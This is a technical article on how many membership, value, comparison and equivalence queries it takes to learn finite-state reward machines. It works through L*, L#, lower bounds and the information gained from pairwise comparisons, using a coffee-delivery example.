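# How many comparisons it takes to learn a finite-state reward: comparison, membership and value queries

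## Reward automata, and the questions a teacher can answer

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process, lets the reward depend only on the latest step: the state the agent was in, the action it took, and the state it reached. In many ordinary tasks, the reward must also depend on earlier steps. If the task is to bring coffee to an office, for example, the agent should be rewarded for entering the office only if it has already fetched the coffee, but its location is the same in either case.

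A reward automaton, which most papers call a reward machine, supplies the missing memory. It is a finite-state machine that moves between a fixed number of internal states as events occur and emits rewards along the way. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) set out the standard definition in *Reward Machines*. They reasoned that since someone has to program the reward anyway, the agent could be shown the program's structure and learn faster from it.

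That assumes somebody can write the machine down. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, call this daunting, since the designer must also specify which events count, and they infer the machine from records of behaviour instead. In an older approach, the learner questions a teacher. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, laid out much of the vocabulary for this approach, in which the learner chooses its own questions about an unknown object and succeeds only if it stops with exactly the right answer. The teacher has to judge particular cases, which is much easier than stating the rule behind them.

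### Events as letters

To define a reward machine, the designer lists a set P of propositions, which are events the agent can detect, such as "the agent has reached the office". After every step, a labelling function returns the set of propositions that are true at that moment, and this set is a single input letter. The machine begins in a start state. In state u, on letter σ, it moves to a new state δ(u, σ) and emits a reward. In the general definition of Toro Icarte and colleagues, this output is itself a function that scores the environment step. This section uses what they call a simple reward machine, which outputs a number, because a teacher can state or rank numbers.

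A letter is a set of propositions, so each new proposition doubles the number of letters, k. Five propositions give k = 2⁵ = 32 letters. For example, "coffee" alone is one letter, "coffee and mail" is another, and "nothing" is a third. The office gridworld in Toro Icarte and colleagues' example has eight propositions (coffee, mail, office, decoration and four marked locations), so there are 256 possible letters. If no two propositions hold in the same cell, only nine letters can occur, the eight single-proposition sets and the empty set, but a learner that does not know the map has to allow for all 256.

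*Online Learning of non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2021) avoids the exponentially large alphabet by having the machine read one observation at a time. Its treasure-hunting example has five events, so the alphabet has five letters plus a "null" observation that never changes the machine's state, instead of the 32 letters the power set would give. However, a transition can no longer depend on a combination, such as reaching the office without breaking a decoration.

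### The coffee machine

Learning theory often uses a slightly different object, the Moore machine, which attaches its outputs to states. In *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023) define it by a finite set of states Q with a start state q₀, a finite input alphabet, a finite set of outputs, a transition function δ and a labelling L that gives each state its output. The final output on a sequence s is f(s) = L(δ(q₀, s)), the label of the state where the sequence ends. A reward machine attaches its rewards to transitions, which makes it a Mealy machine, and either kind can be converted into the other.

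The coffee machine (the automaton, not the appliance) has two letters, c for getting coffee and o for reaching the office, and three states.

| State | Output | Next state after c | Next state after o |
|---|---|---|---|
| no coffee (start) | 0 | has coffee | no coffee |
| has coffee | 0 | has coffee | delivered |
| delivered | 1 | delivered | delivered |

The sequence co ends in "delivered" and has final output 1. The sequence oc ends in "has coffee" and has final output 0, because the agent went to the office before getting coffee. In general, the output is 1 exactly when some c comes before some o. With two propositions the full alphabet would have four letters, but the example omits the empty set, which would change nothing, and the set with both events, which cannot occur if coffee and office are in different places.

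The machine needs all three states, even though two of them have the same output. The output is 0 after both the empty sequence and c, but appending o to each gives 0 and 1, so the two histories must lead to different states. The third state, "delivered", has a different output from both. The learner has to discover the difference between "no coffee" and "has coffee" even though the current output is the same in both states, and most of the work in learning an automaton is finding differences of this kind.

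Toro Icarte and colleagues' version of the errand differs in that breaking a decoration ends the episode with no reward, and the reward of 1 comes only once, on the transition into a terminal state. To turn such a machine into a Moore machine, Hsiung and colleagues add an absorbing state, HALT, for everything that follows a terminal state. If the coffee errand gives its reward only once, the conversion yields four states (no coffee, has coffee, just delivered, HALT), and only "just delivered" outputs 1. In their own toy example, a reward machine with two states becomes a Moore machine with three. The number of states, n, therefore depends a little on whether one counts the reward machine or the Moore machine.

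### Four kinds of question

In a membership query, the learner shows the teacher one sequence and asks whether it is acceptable. The answer is one bit, yes or no. If output 1 means "acceptable", the teacher says yes to co and no to oc. The coffee machine has only two outputs, so this answer determines the sequence's final output. With three or more distinct outputs, a yes or no cannot distinguish all of them.

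A value query returns a numerical reward. Rens and colleagues use queries of this kind but keep the older name, membership queries. The learner submits a sequence of observations and gets back the rewards along it. In the treasure hunt, the rewards for obtaining a map, hiring a guide, reaching the treasure and selling it to a jeweller are 10, 70, 95 and 180. A value query about the final output alone would return 180. Their teacher is the environment, so the learner can ask about a sequence only by making it happen. Because its actions have random effects, it must first compute the behaviour most likely to produce the sequence, or the one expected to produce it in the fewest actions.

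A comparison query, which many papers call a preference query, shows two sequences and asks which is better. Hsiung and colleagues allow three answers: the left one, the right one, or equal. They assume that the teacher's judgements form a total preorder, meaning that any two sequences are comparable, ties may occur, and the judgements are transitive. A forced-choice query doesn't allow "equal", so the teacher must name a winner even when there is none. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) instead adds a fourth answer, "incomparable". A simulated teacher decides whether two sequences are equal by comparing two numbers, but how often people answer "equal" depends partly on habit. Among the annotators in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgement, the share of ties ranged from 0%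 to 25.7%, and those who declared more ties tended to agree less with the consensus.

An equivalence query presents a complete hypothesis to the teacher, who either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a sequence on which the hypothesis is wrong. Suppose the learner proposes a two-state machine that emits 1 as soon as it has read an o. The one-letter sequence o is a counterexample. Hsiung and colleagues have the teacher also supply the correct output for the counterexample, which gives the learner more help than Angluin's definition does. The learner needs some question of this sort when the number of states has no known limit, because a machine can agree with the coffee machine on every sequence of up to a hundred letters and differ from it on longer ones.

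Angluin remarked that we should not expect a human expert to answer equivalence queries correctly, and she replaced them with sampling. The learner draws random sequences with their correct labels and checks the hypothesis against them. A mismatch serves as the counterexample, and if the hypothesis agrees with enough samples, the learner stops. The final machine is then probably approximately correct rather than exactly right, meaning that with high probability it errs on only a small fraction of sequences drawn from the same distribution.

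### Why anyone asks people to compare

If a teacher can state exact values, the learner doesn't need to ask for comparisons, because it can subtract one value from the other. People can't state exact values, and a fair number of studies find that they order two things more consistently than they rate one thing on a scale.

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reports seven experiments on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, in which comparisons derived by subtracting people's scores very often contained more errors than comparisons people made directly. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), raters of machine translations agreed with their own earlier judgements more when comparing pairs (0.51 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement) than when using a five-point scale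 (0.40). Different raters agreed with each other about equally poorly on both tasks, and slightly better on the ratings after a correction for each rater's personal scale.

The largest gap between comparisons and rubric scores is in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), where practising lawyers judged drafts that a language model had written at three deliberately different levels of quality. Comparisons recovered the intended order with a mean rank correlation of 0.908, against 0.150 for rubric scores, in less than half the time. However, that figure pools many answers. Measured judgement by judgement, comparisons reached a win rate of only 0.669 (rubrics reached 0.542), whereas the teacher in exact learning theory never errs. Comparisons are also not always quicker. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), participants giving feedback on simulated control tasks managed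 about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. The people in these studies judged drafts, translations and simulated movement, which differs from judging a history in which an early event changes what a later one is worth.

### What a comparison compares

"Which of these two is better?" can mean at least three things, and a learner built for one meaning will draw false conclusions from answers that use another. The sequences co and coo show the difference. The agent delivers the coffee in both, but in coo it then reaches the office again. In the last row, we assume the coffee machine emits the output of each state it enters.

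| The teacher compares | co | coo | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| final outputs | 1 | 1 | equal |
| acceptance, with any order inside a class | accepted | accepted | any answer is possible |
| returns | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | coo is better |

Hsiung and colleagues compare final outputs. The teacher prefers whichever sequence ends in the state with the higher label, and answers "equal" when the labels are the same. Each answer therefore gives an equation or an inequality between two outputs.

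Shah and colleagues ask less of the teacher. Their learner only has to find the set of acceptable sequences. Their one condition on the answers, membership-respecting preference, is that the teacher never ranks an unacceptable sequence above or level with an acceptable one. The teacher can have any preferences among acceptable sequences, and likewise among unacceptable ones. A teacher may prefer co because it is shorter, or coo because the agent went back to check, or may decline to compare them. A learner that treated a preference for co as a difference in output would add a state that the true automaton doesn't have. The condition suits people well, since someone who accepts two routes will usually still like one of them more.

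The return, which a reinforcement-learning agent maximises, is the sum of the rewards along the whole sequence. The final output alone does not determine it. If the errand gives a single reward of 1 at the moment of delivery, co and coo both return 1 and the teacher should call them equal. If the "delivered" state gives a reward of 1 at every step, co, coo, cooo and so on return 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no finite set of outputs can contain all these values. Toro Icarte and colleagues also allow a discount factor γ, which multiplies the reward by γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9 and a single reward at delivery, co returns 0.9 and cco returns 0.81, so a teacher who compares discounted returns prefers the quicker delivery.

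The two readings give different results on the treasure hunt of Rens and colleagues, even with its original rewards. An agent that buys equipment instead of hiring a guide receives 10, 80, 80 and 180, a total of 350. The route with the guide also ends on 180, so the final outputs tie, but its total is 355.

### Counting the questions

The query complexity of learning a reward automaton is the number of questions the learner may need in the worst case, as a function of the size of the problem. The worst case includes the teacher's choice of counterexamples, so a successful method must work whichever ones the teacher returns.

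| Symbol | Meaning | In the coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| n | number of states | 3 |
| k | size of the input alphabet | 2 |
| V | number of distinct outputs | 2 |
| m | length of the longest counterexample | up to the teacher |
| N | number of distinct sequences the learner asks about | up to the learner |

N matters because the number of questions can differ from the number of sequences when each question involves two sequences. Ten sequences allow ten value queries but 45 pairwise comparisons, and much of the theory concerns how few of those comparisons a learner needs.

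A learner may need few questions but an enormous amount of computation. Angluin describes a majority-vote strategy for a finite list of hypotheses. The learner always proposes the set of sequences that most of the remaining hypotheses would accept, so every counterexample eliminates at least half of them. There are at most 10²⁰ × 2¹⁰, or about 10²³, Moore machines with ten states, two letters and two outputs, and halving reduces that to one in fewer than 80 questions. But the learner would have to keep track of 10²³ candidates, and Angluin calls the direct implementation infeasible for most domains.

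The length of the sequences also doesn't affect the count. Comparing two five-letter sequences counts as one question, and so does comparing two five-hundred-letter sequences, though anyone would find the second harder. Shah and colleagues partly account for effort by giving each kind of question its own weight, so that the total is a × (membership queries) + b × (comparison queries). When a equals b, the two kinds count equally, and raising a favours comparisons. The formula leaves out equivalence queries, although each one requires the teacher to check an entire machine.

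## How many membership, value and equivalence queries exact learning needs

Most methods for learning an automaton by questioning a teacher descend from L*, which Angluin published in 1987. L* uses membership and equivalence queries, and the number it needs grows polynomially with the number of states and the length of the counterexamples. It searches systematically for continuations that separate states with the same output, such as "no coffee" and "has coffee".

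### How L* works

The learner records the teacher's answers in a table. Each row belongs to a prefix, a sequence that takes the machine from its start to some state, and each column belongs to a suffix, which the machine reads from there. Each entry is the final output on the prefix followed by the suffix, and filling it takes one membership query. If two rows differ, their prefixes lead to different states, because some suffix produces different outputs after each prefix. If two rows agree, the prefixes may lead to the same state, or the table may lack the suffix that would separate them. The learner assumes they lead to the same state until an answer contradicts it.

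The upper part of the table holds the prefixes that represent states. The lower part holds each of those prefixes extended by one letter, which shows where the transitions lead. The survey *Model Learning* (Ali, Sun and Zhao, 2019) describes how the learner works on the table until it is closed and consistent, and only then builds a hypothesis.

A table is closed if every lower row matches some upper row. If a lower row matches none, its prefix leads to a state that the upper part lacks, so the learner moves that prefix up. A table is consistent if, whenever two upper prefixes have equal rows, appending the same letter to both gives prefixes that also have equal rows. If the new rows differ, the two original prefixes lead to different states, and the learner adds a column for the appended letter followed by a suffix on which the new rows differ.

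*Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning* (Zetzsche, 2023) gives a small example in which closedness fails. The alphabet has one letter, *a*, and the teacher accepts every sequence except the single *a*. The teacher answers yes for the empty sequence and no for *a*, so no upper row matches the row for *a*, and the learner moves that row up before asking any equivalence query. It then proposes a two-state machine that alternates between yes and no. The teacher returns *aaa*, which the target accepts and the hypothesis rejects, and the learner then finds the third state.

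In Angluin's original version, the learner adds the counterexample and all its prefixes to the upper part of the table, fills in the new cells and repairs the table. The repaired table has at least one more distinct row. Angluin proved that the old hypothesis was the only machine of its size or smaller that fitted the old table, so any machine that also fits the counterexample needs more states. The table cannot have more than n distinct rows, so at most n − 1 hypotheses can fail.

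### The coffee machine, question by question

Let ε be the empty sequence. The learner begins with ε as its only upper prefix and only suffix, and asks about ε, c and o. All three outputs are 0. The table is closed and consistent, and the first hypothesis has a single state that always outputs 0. The shortest counterexample is co.

The learner adds c and co to the upper part and asks about co, cc, coc and coo. The outputs are 1, 0, 1 and 1. The table is closed but not consistent, because the rows for ε and c both contain only a 0, but appending o gives 0 for o and 1 for co. The learner therefore adds the suffix o as a column, which takes four more questions, about oo, cco, coco and cooo.

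| Prefix | Suffix ε | Suffix o | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 0 | no coffee |
| c | 0 | 1 | has coffee |
| co | 1 | 1 | delivered |
| o | 0 | 0 | no coffee |
| cc | 0 | 1 | has coffee |
| coc | 1 | 1 | delivered |
| coo | 1 | 1 | delivered |

The first three rows form the upper part of the table. The table now gives the machine from the previous section, and the teacher confirms it. The 14 cells contain 11 distinct sequences, because o, co and coo each fill two cells, so the run takes 11 membership queries and 2 equivalence queries. The counterexample already implies the output of co, so a learner could skip that query.

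Four of the 11 answers, those for ε, c, o and co, prove that the machine has at least three states. *Bounds in Query Learning* (Chase and Freitag, 2019) gives the general form of this argument. If a set of sequences needs more than n states, then some n + 1 histories lead to different states, and each pair of histories has a continuation that separates it. Two answers per pair are enough to show this, so n(n + 1) answers can always rule out every machine with n states or fewer. For n = 2 that is six answers, but here four are enough because some of the six coincide. The other seven questions in the coffee run establish where the transitions lead.

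Zetzsche uses a later variant, by Maler and Pnueli, in which the learner adds every suffix of the counterexample as a column instead of adding its prefixes as rows. This keeps the upper rows distinct, so the learner can skip the consistency check. On the coffee machine, the variant adds the column co as well as o, and the run takes 15 membership queries.

### Counting the cells

The size of the table gives a bound for L*. The upper part begins with one prefix. It gains at most n − 1 prefixes when the learner repairs closedness, and at most m for each of the n − 1 possible counterexamples. The lower part has k times as many rows. Each repair of consistency adds a column and at least one distinct row, so there are at most n columns. In total the learner needs at most

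(k + 1) × (n + m(n − 1)) × n

membership queries, which grows as kmn². Chase and Freitag cite the same growth, mn², for an alphabet of two letters. For the coffee machine with m = 2 the formula gives 63, against the 11 queries that the learner actually used.

The factor m is a problem because the teacher chooses the counterexamples. A 500-letter counterexample adds up to 500 rows to the upper part, although the learner may need only one of its suffixes. Rivest and Schapire showed how to locate that suffix by binary search. The learner cuts the counterexample at some point, replaces everything before the cut with the prefix of the state the hypothesis would be in at that point, and queries the result. If the cut is at the beginning, the query returns the true output, and if it is at the end, the query returns the hypothesis's wrong prediction. The answer therefore changes somewhere in between,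 and the suffix after that point separates two states that the hypothesis had merged.

A cut at the beginning of the coffee machine's counterexample co leaves the string unchanged, with output 1. A cut after c replaces c with ε, because the one-state hypothesis is still in the state for ε, so the learner asks about o and gets 0. Since the output changed, the suffix o separates c from ε, as the consistency check also showed. For a counterexample of 500 letters, the search takes about nine questions.

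### L# and its exact bound

*A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) introduces L#, an algorithm that replaces the table with a tree of all the sequences the learner has asked about. L# learns Mealy machines, and each question is an output query, for which the teacher returns the output after every letter of the sequence.

Two nodes of the tree are apart if some continuation already recorded below both of them gives different outputs. Nodes that are apart must be different states, and no later answer can change that. The learner maintains a basis, which is a set of nodes that are all apart from each other, one for each state found so far. The nodes one letter beyond the basis form the frontier. The learner then applies whichever of these rules fits:

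- If a frontier node is apart from every basis node, it is a new state and joins the basis. This costs no query.
- If the learner has not yet seen where some letter leads from a basis node, it asks.
- If a frontier node could still be the same state as either of two basis nodes, the learner takes a continuation that separates those two and tries it on the frontier node. Whatever the output is, it differs from the output of at least one of the two, so the query eliminates at least one candidate.
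- If every frontier node has one candidate left, the learner submits a hypothesis.

Vaandrager and colleagues prove that L# needs O(kn² + n log m) output queries, where O( ) hides constant factors, and at most n − 1 equivalence queries. The kn² term arises because there are at most kn transitions, each with at most n − 1 wrong destinations for the learner to eliminate. The n log m term comes from binary search on the counterexamples. The limit of n − 1 equivalence queries must leave out the final, successful one, since even a one-state machine needs the teacher's confirmation. They also bound the total length of all the sequences by O(kmn² + nm log m) letters, which matters if longer sequences take the teacher more effort.

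The coffee machine is too small for L# to show an advantage. With the shortest counterexamples (co, then coc), the learner needs three equivalence queries and between 9 and 11 output queries, depending on which separating continuations it picks. For example, appending c to coc rules out both "no coffee" and "has coffee", whereas appending o rules out only "no coffee", so the learner needs a second output query. Vaandrager and colleagues also describe a version of L# that picks the more efficient continuations.

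Wissmann (2026), in *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning*, proved the bound again in Agda, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a proof. The result has explicit constants. L# needs at most

(k + 1) × n × (n + 1) + (n + 1) × ⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1

queries, counting output and equivalence queries together. (The brackets mean rounding up.) For the coffee machine with m = 2 this gives 41. Wissmann also proved that the bound is the same whether the teacher returns all the outputs along the sequence or only the last one. This is a statement about an upper bound, and a learner might still save questions in practice by using the intermediate outputs.

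The bounds describe the worst case, and L# needed far fewer queries on the machines that Vaandrager and colleagues tested. They learned models of bank cards and of network protocols such as SSH and TLS, the largest with 66 states and 13 inputs. L# needed between kn and 4kn output queries. For the largest model, 4kn is 3,432 and kn² is 56,628. L# used between one and four queries on average to identify the state a transition leads to, while the worst case allows one query per wrong state.

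### What no learner can avoid

If a learner gets only yes-or-no answers, q answers can distinguish at most 2^q machines. To prove a lower bound on the number of queries, it is therefore enough to find a large family of n-state machines that all accept different sets of sequences.

Suppose the n states form a circle and the letter a moves the machine one step around it. State 0 is both the start state and the only accepting state. From each state, each of the other k − 1 letters may lead to any of the n states, so there are n^((k−1)n) such machines. They all accept different sets. For another letter b, the sequence of i copies of a, then b, then j more copies of a is accepted for exactly one j between 0 and n − 1, and that j determines where b leads from state i. Two machines that differ in any destination therefore disagree on one of these sequences.

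A learner without equivalence queries therefore needs at least (k − 1) n log₂ n membership queries for some machine in the family. This bound is 47 for six states and four letters, and 481 for six states and 32 letters, the alphabet that five propositions produce. Choosing questions at random doesn't help much. In *On Exact Learning Monotone DNF from Membership Queries*, Abasi, Bshouty and Mazzawi (2014) proved that a randomized learner that succeeds with probability at least 3/4 needs at most one question fewer than the logarithm of the number of candidates. They believed the result was folklore but could not find a proof in the literature.

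| n | k | m | Least number of membership queries, no equivalence queries | L*, membership queries at most | L#, both kinds at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 63 | 41 |
| 6 | 4 | 16 | 47 | 2,580 | 239 |
| 6 | 32 | 16 | 481 | 17,028 | 1,415 |
| 10 | 4 | 16 | 100 | 7,700 | 595 |

The table uses the formulas above, and alphabet size has the largest effect in it. The one-event-at-a-time alphabet of Rens and colleagues reduces the 32 letters to six, which lowers the L# bound for six states from 1,415 to 323 if the task needs no extra states to remember combinations of events.

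Counting alone cannot give a much larger figure. Chase and Freitag cite an upper bound on the number of automata with n states and two letters, and its logarithm also grows as n log₂ n. However, a yes-or-no answer can give much less than one bit of information when one of the answers is very unlikely, so a different family of machines, for which this happens, can give a larger figure.

A machine can be built from a corridor of r states, a ring of r states and a dead end, so that n = 2r + 1. The letter a moves the machine along the corridor or around the ring, and from the end of the corridor to the dead end. Each of the other k − 1 letters takes the machine from a corridor state to some unknown ring state, and from any ring state to the dead end. One ring state accepts. A sequence can test only one unknown transition, because a second letter other than a always leads to rejection. Each question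 amounts to "does this letter, from this corridor state, lead to this ring state?", and the teacher can keep answering no until one possibility is left. Each of the (k − 1)r unknown transitions therefore takes r − 1 questions. The total is (k − 1)r(r − 1), or about kn²/4 for large alphabets, which exceeds the counting bound from about 23 states upwards.

Equivalence queries can reduce this number, but each counterexample settles at most one unknown transition and so replaces at most r − 1 membership queries. A learner that makes at most n − 1 unsuccessful equivalence queries, as L# does, still needs at least (k − 3) r (r − 1) membership queries. So for four or more letters, the kn² term in the L# bound is necessary up to a constant factor, unless the learner asks more equivalence queries.

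Chase and Freitag use a known inequality that gives a lower bound for a learner that may ask any number of equivalence queries. The total number of membership and equivalence queries is at least a fixed fraction, between a quarter and a half, of the family's Littlestone dimension. This dimension is the largest number of times in a row that a teacher can contradict the learner's prediction about a sequence while some machine in the family still fits all the answers. The bound holds even if the hypotheses need not be automata.

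When n is a power of two, we can choose the accepting states on the circle so that every stretch of log₂ n neighbouring states has a different pattern of yes and no. With four states, the pattern no, no, yes, yes works because the four neighbouring pairs around the circle are all different. Adding a few copies of a after the letter b then reveals b's destination as a binary number, and the teacher can choose each digit freely. This gives (k − 1) n log₂ n sequences with independent outputs, so the dimension is at least that large. Unlimited equivalence queries therefore cannot reduce the worst case for n-state machines below a constant fraction of the counting bound.

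Balcázar, Díaz, Gavaldà and Watanabe (1997) and Kruger, Garhewal and Vaandrager (2023) also studied lower bounds for learning automata. Wissmann, who cites both, points out that the earlier proofs are all pen-and-paper and leave implicit whether the learner or the teacher's machine is chosen first. The order matters because, if the machine is chosen first, some learner will guess it at once.

### Why the learner needs counterexamples

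Suppose a task rewards the agent only if it performs eight particular events in the right order, like the code of a combination lock. With four possible events, a ten-state machine represents this task. Nine states record how many correct events have been entered, from zero to eight, and the tenth is a dead state that follows any mistake. There are 4⁸ = 65,536 possible codes. A learner that asks only membership queries has to try them one at a time, because every wrong code gets the same answer, which rules out only that code. In general, learning a machine with n states and k possible events that accepts one sequence of length n − 2 takes about k^(n−2) membership queries.

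Zetzsche recounts that Moore showed membership queries alone cannot identify an automaton in finite time, and that Angluin then showed a learner that knows the number of states n in advance can do so, but needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. Value queries don't help with the combination lock either, because every wrong code has value 0.

The learner can avoid the search with a single equivalence query. It proposes a machine that accepts nothing, and the only possible counterexample is the code itself. L# then needs at most 584 queries to recover the whole machine. This large reduction is possible only because the teacher supplies the code, which was the hard sequence to find.

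Equivalence queries help because of the counterexamples they return. Wissmann proved in Agda that if the teacher answers an equivalence query with a bare "no", no learner can succeed with polynomially many queries, for any alphabet with at least two letters. In the proof, the teacher rules out at most one code per query. For a membership query, it rules out the code being queried. For an equivalence query, it answers "no" and, if the hypothesis accepts any code of the right length, rules out one such code. If the codes are long enough, at least one is left after any polynomial number of queries, and it fits all the answers.

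Equivalence queries also take the most work in practice. Vaandrager and colleagues had to replace them with tests on many sequences (discussed two sections below), and these tests accounted for most of the letters the learner sent to the system. They cite an industrial study that learned models of 134 of the 202 software components it tried within its time limit. One of the study's main conclusions was that checking hypotheses was the bottleneck. A random eight-event test would find the combination lock's code with probability 1 in 65,536.

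### What a numerical answer adds

The learner can run L* or L# unchanged with value queries. The table cells contain numbers instead of yes or no, so a single column can separate more states. Suppose a machine has four letters and six states, each with a different output. One value query then identifies the state that a sequence ends in. The first closed table has kn + 1 = 25 entries, and the first hypothesis is correct. Counting gives a lower bound of (k − 1)n = 18 rather than 47, because each answer has six possibilities instead of two.

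Here the learner uses the answers only to check whether two numbers are equal. A weighted automaton also adds and multiplies numbers. Its state is a list of d numbers, where d is its dimension. Each letter applies a fixed linear map to the list, so each new entry is a weighted sum of the old ones. The output is a weighted sum of the entries in the final list.

Any Moore machine with n states is a weighted automaton of dimension n, whose list has a 1 in the position of the current state and a 0 everywhere else. A reward machine's return needs one more entry to hold the running total, so the dimension is at most n + 1. If the "delivered" state of the coffee machine gives a reward of 1 at every step, the list after co is (0, 0, 1, 1) and the list after coo is (0, 0, 1, 2). No Moore machine can output these returns, which grow without bound, but a weighted automaton of dimension 4 can. Discounting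 requires no further entries. The 1 that marks the current state is multiplied by γ at every step, and the learner's model adds each reward to the total with that weight.

Bergadano and Varricchio, and later Beimel and colleagues, showed that a learner can recover a weighted automaton from polynomially many value queries together with equivalence queries. Zetzsche notes that L* inspired the first algorithm of this kind, which handled rational weights, and that later work extended it to arbitrary fields (number systems with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division).

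An L* learner moves a prefix up if its row differs from every upper row. The main change for weighted automata is that the learner moves a prefix up only if its row is not a weighted sum of the upper rows. At most d rows can be independent in this sense, so the table has at most d upper rows, kd lower rows and d columns, which makes (k + 1)d² value queries. Each counterexample requires a binary search that reads a whole row at every step, which adds about d² log₂ m queries over the entire run. For the return of a reward machine with six states and four letters, d is at most 7, and with m = 16 the total comes to about 441.

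That is more than the 239 queries L# needs for a machine of the same size, although L# learns the individual outputs and the weighted learner gets only the total. The linear test has an advantage when the rewards add up. Suppose an agent can collect ten coins, each with its own value, and the output is the total value of the coins collected so far, counting each coin once. A Moore machine has to track which coins the agent has, so it needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and L* must query at least 10,241 sequences. A weighted automaton needs only 11 numbers, a constant and, for each coin, one that records whether it is still missing. Its table has 1,331 entries, and the binary searches add a few hundred more queries.

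The learner gets this saving only if the values are exact. A small error in one answer can make a row look independent of the others when it isn't, and the learner then adds a dimension that the true function doesn't have. The result is also harder to read than a reward machine, because the d numbers need not correspond to states that a person would recognise, and some may be negative. The test also adds and multiplies the teacher's answers, so it needs numerical values, which a teacher who can say only which of two sequences is better doesn't provide.

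## What one comparison reveals, and what it cannot settle

How much a comparison reveals depends on what the teacher compares and whether "equal" is a possible answer. We can measure the difference in bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both are equally likely.

### Counting the answers in bits

Suppose each sequence has output 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. A membership query then gives 1 bit. The outputs of two unknown sequences x and y are equally likely to be 00, 01, 10 or 11, so the learner lacks 2 bits. Half the time, a three-way comparison returns "equal", which leaves 00 and 11, so 1 bit is still missing. Otherwise, the teacher names a winner, and the learner knows both outputs. On average half a bit is still missing, so the comparison gives 1.5 bits.

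Now suppose the teacher must name a winner and tosses a coin when the outputs are equal. If the teacher picks x, this excludes only the pair 01. The pair 10 now has probability 1/2, and 00 and 11 have 1/4 each. That leaves 1.5 bits missing, so the forced choice has given only half a bit.

With V equally likely outputs, the same calculation gives these figures.

| Number of outputs, V | Value query | Three-way comparison | Forced choice, coin toss on ties |
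|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.585 | 1.585 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.561 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.419 | 0.875 |

A value query can give log₂ V bits, which grows without limit as the number of outputs V increases. A three-way comparison, with its three possible answers, gives at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. When there are many outputs, ties are rare, so three-way comparisons and forced choices both give about 1 bit. Shah and colleagues repeat a view from earlier robotics work that comparisons are more accurate than membership answers but less informative. With two outputs, forced choices are less informative than membership answers, but three-way comparisons are not.

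A learner can keep up the rate of 1.5 bits per comparison. It pairs up 1,000 sequences and compares the members of each pair. About 250 pairs tie, and the learner can treat each tied pair as a single unknown because its two members have the same output. It then pairs up these 250 unknowns, and so on. On average it needs about 667 comparisons, instead of 1,000 membership queries. But if all 1,000 sequences have the same output, it needs 999 comparisons to establish that, and still has to ask whether the output is 0 or 1.

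The counting argument of the previous section also applies to comparisons. Since q three-way answers can distinguish at most 3^q machines, the lower bound for six states and four letters drops from 47 membership queries to 30 comparisons, and the bound for 32 letters drops from 481 to 304.

### When the teacher may rank within a class

The figure of 1.5 bits assumes that the teacher says "equal" whenever the outputs are equal. Shah and colleagues' membership-respecting condition drops this assumption and requires only that no unacceptable sequence ranks above or level with an acceptable one.

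| Answer | Pairs left if the teacher compares final outputs | Pairs left if the order is only membership-respecting |
|---|---|---|
| x is better | x accepted, y rejected | x accepted, y rejected; both accepted; both rejected |
| equal | both accepted; both rejected | both accepted; both rejected |
| incomparable | (not a possible answer) | all four |

A strict answer therefore excludes only one of the four pairs, the one in which the loser is acceptable and the winner is not. A forced choice excludes the same pair, because a winner chosen by coin toss looks the same as one chosen by preference. If the learner can ask again, it may be able to distinguish them, because a new coin toss may come out the other way while a settled preference always gives the same answer.

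The learner can still rule out some hypotheses without asking a membership query. Suppose one hypothesis accepts co but not oc, and another accepts oc but not co. If the teacher prefers one sequence, the hypothesis that rejects it is wrong. If the teacher calls the sequences equal, both hypotheses are wrong. This works whenever each hypothesis accepts some sequence that the other rejects, unless the teacher declines to compare the two sequences.

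Comparisons can fail to tell two languages apart when one language (the set of sequences a machine accepts) contains the other. Suppose a teacher ranks careful deliveries above deliveries that break a decoration, and ranks both above no delivery. This order respects both the language "coffee delivered" and the smaller language "coffee delivered, nothing broken". No number of comparisons will reveal whether a delivery that breaks a decoration is acceptable, but one membership query will. Shah and colleagues give the example of a maze in which the teacher prefers shorter paths and accepts any path below some length. The order is the same whatever the limit is. They also note that every order respects the empty language, which contains no sequences, and the full language, which contains every sequence. Comparisons of this kind can therefore never identify the language on their own.

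Comparisons can replace most of the membership queries, however. If the learner knows the complete order of 100 sequences, the acceptable ones are all at the top, and binary search finds the cut-off among its 101 possible places with at most seven membership queries. Sorting the 100 sequences first would take at least 525 comparisons, but the learner doesn't need the full order. It can pick a sequence at random, ask whether it is acceptable, and compare all the undecided sequences with it. If the chosen sequence is acceptable, so is everything better. If it isn't, everything worse is also unacceptable. The learner then repeats this with the sequences still undecided. When half of the 100 sequences are acceptable and the teacher always names a winner, this takes about 312 comparisons and nine membership queries on average. The learner saves 91 membership queries and makes about 3.4 comparisons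 for each one saved. By the weighted total of Shah and colleagues, this is better if a membership query has more than 3.4 times the weight of a comparison.

Comparisons can also expose the teacher's mistakes. If a teacher prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one answer is wrong. Membership answers about three different sequences cannot contradict each other like this. Shah and colleagues' learner looks for such cycles, and for cases where the teacher ranked a rejected sequence above an accepted one. It drops the conflicting answers or alerts the user, but it does not detect a wrong answer that conflicts with no others.

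### Trading comparisons for values

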